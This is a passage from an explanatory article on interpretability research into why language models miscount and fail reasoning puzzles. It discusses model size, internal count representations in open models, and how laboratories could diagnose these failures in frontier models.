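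Model size alone doesn't predict these failures. The gap that Ding and Zhang measured hardly changed between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. In the card problems, larger models did better but still failed most of the time. In the apple task, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 counted correctly, and Venkatesh found no late block in them that replaced the right number. But the 3B version answered 10 instead of 9 when one of the ten words was "banana". Some of its layers attended two to four times as much to "banana" as to a typical "apple". Venkatesh interprets this as another unused representation, but attention to the odd word doesn't show that the model represented a total of nine.

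Frontier models behave similarly in some respects. Dai and Fan tested 126 models, including proprietary ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same sudden jump to round numbers. Versions trained to reason often used several times as many tokens without counting much further. But similar behaviour can have different causes, and Dai and Fan warn that their results about model internals come only from open models and may not describe how every model fails. They did find a similar count-related direction in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which has a different design from Gemma.

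The laboratories are better placed to run these tests because they can see inside their own models. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced and edited intermediate steps in a commercial model, though their clearest examples were mostly of answers it got right. Lepori did the work on hidden grids while at Google DeepMind, but that paper reports only outputs for Gemini, and its internal evidence comes from open models. To diagnose a frontier model's failures, a laboratory would need to apply the same methods to questions the model gets wrong and compare them with matched questions it gets right.
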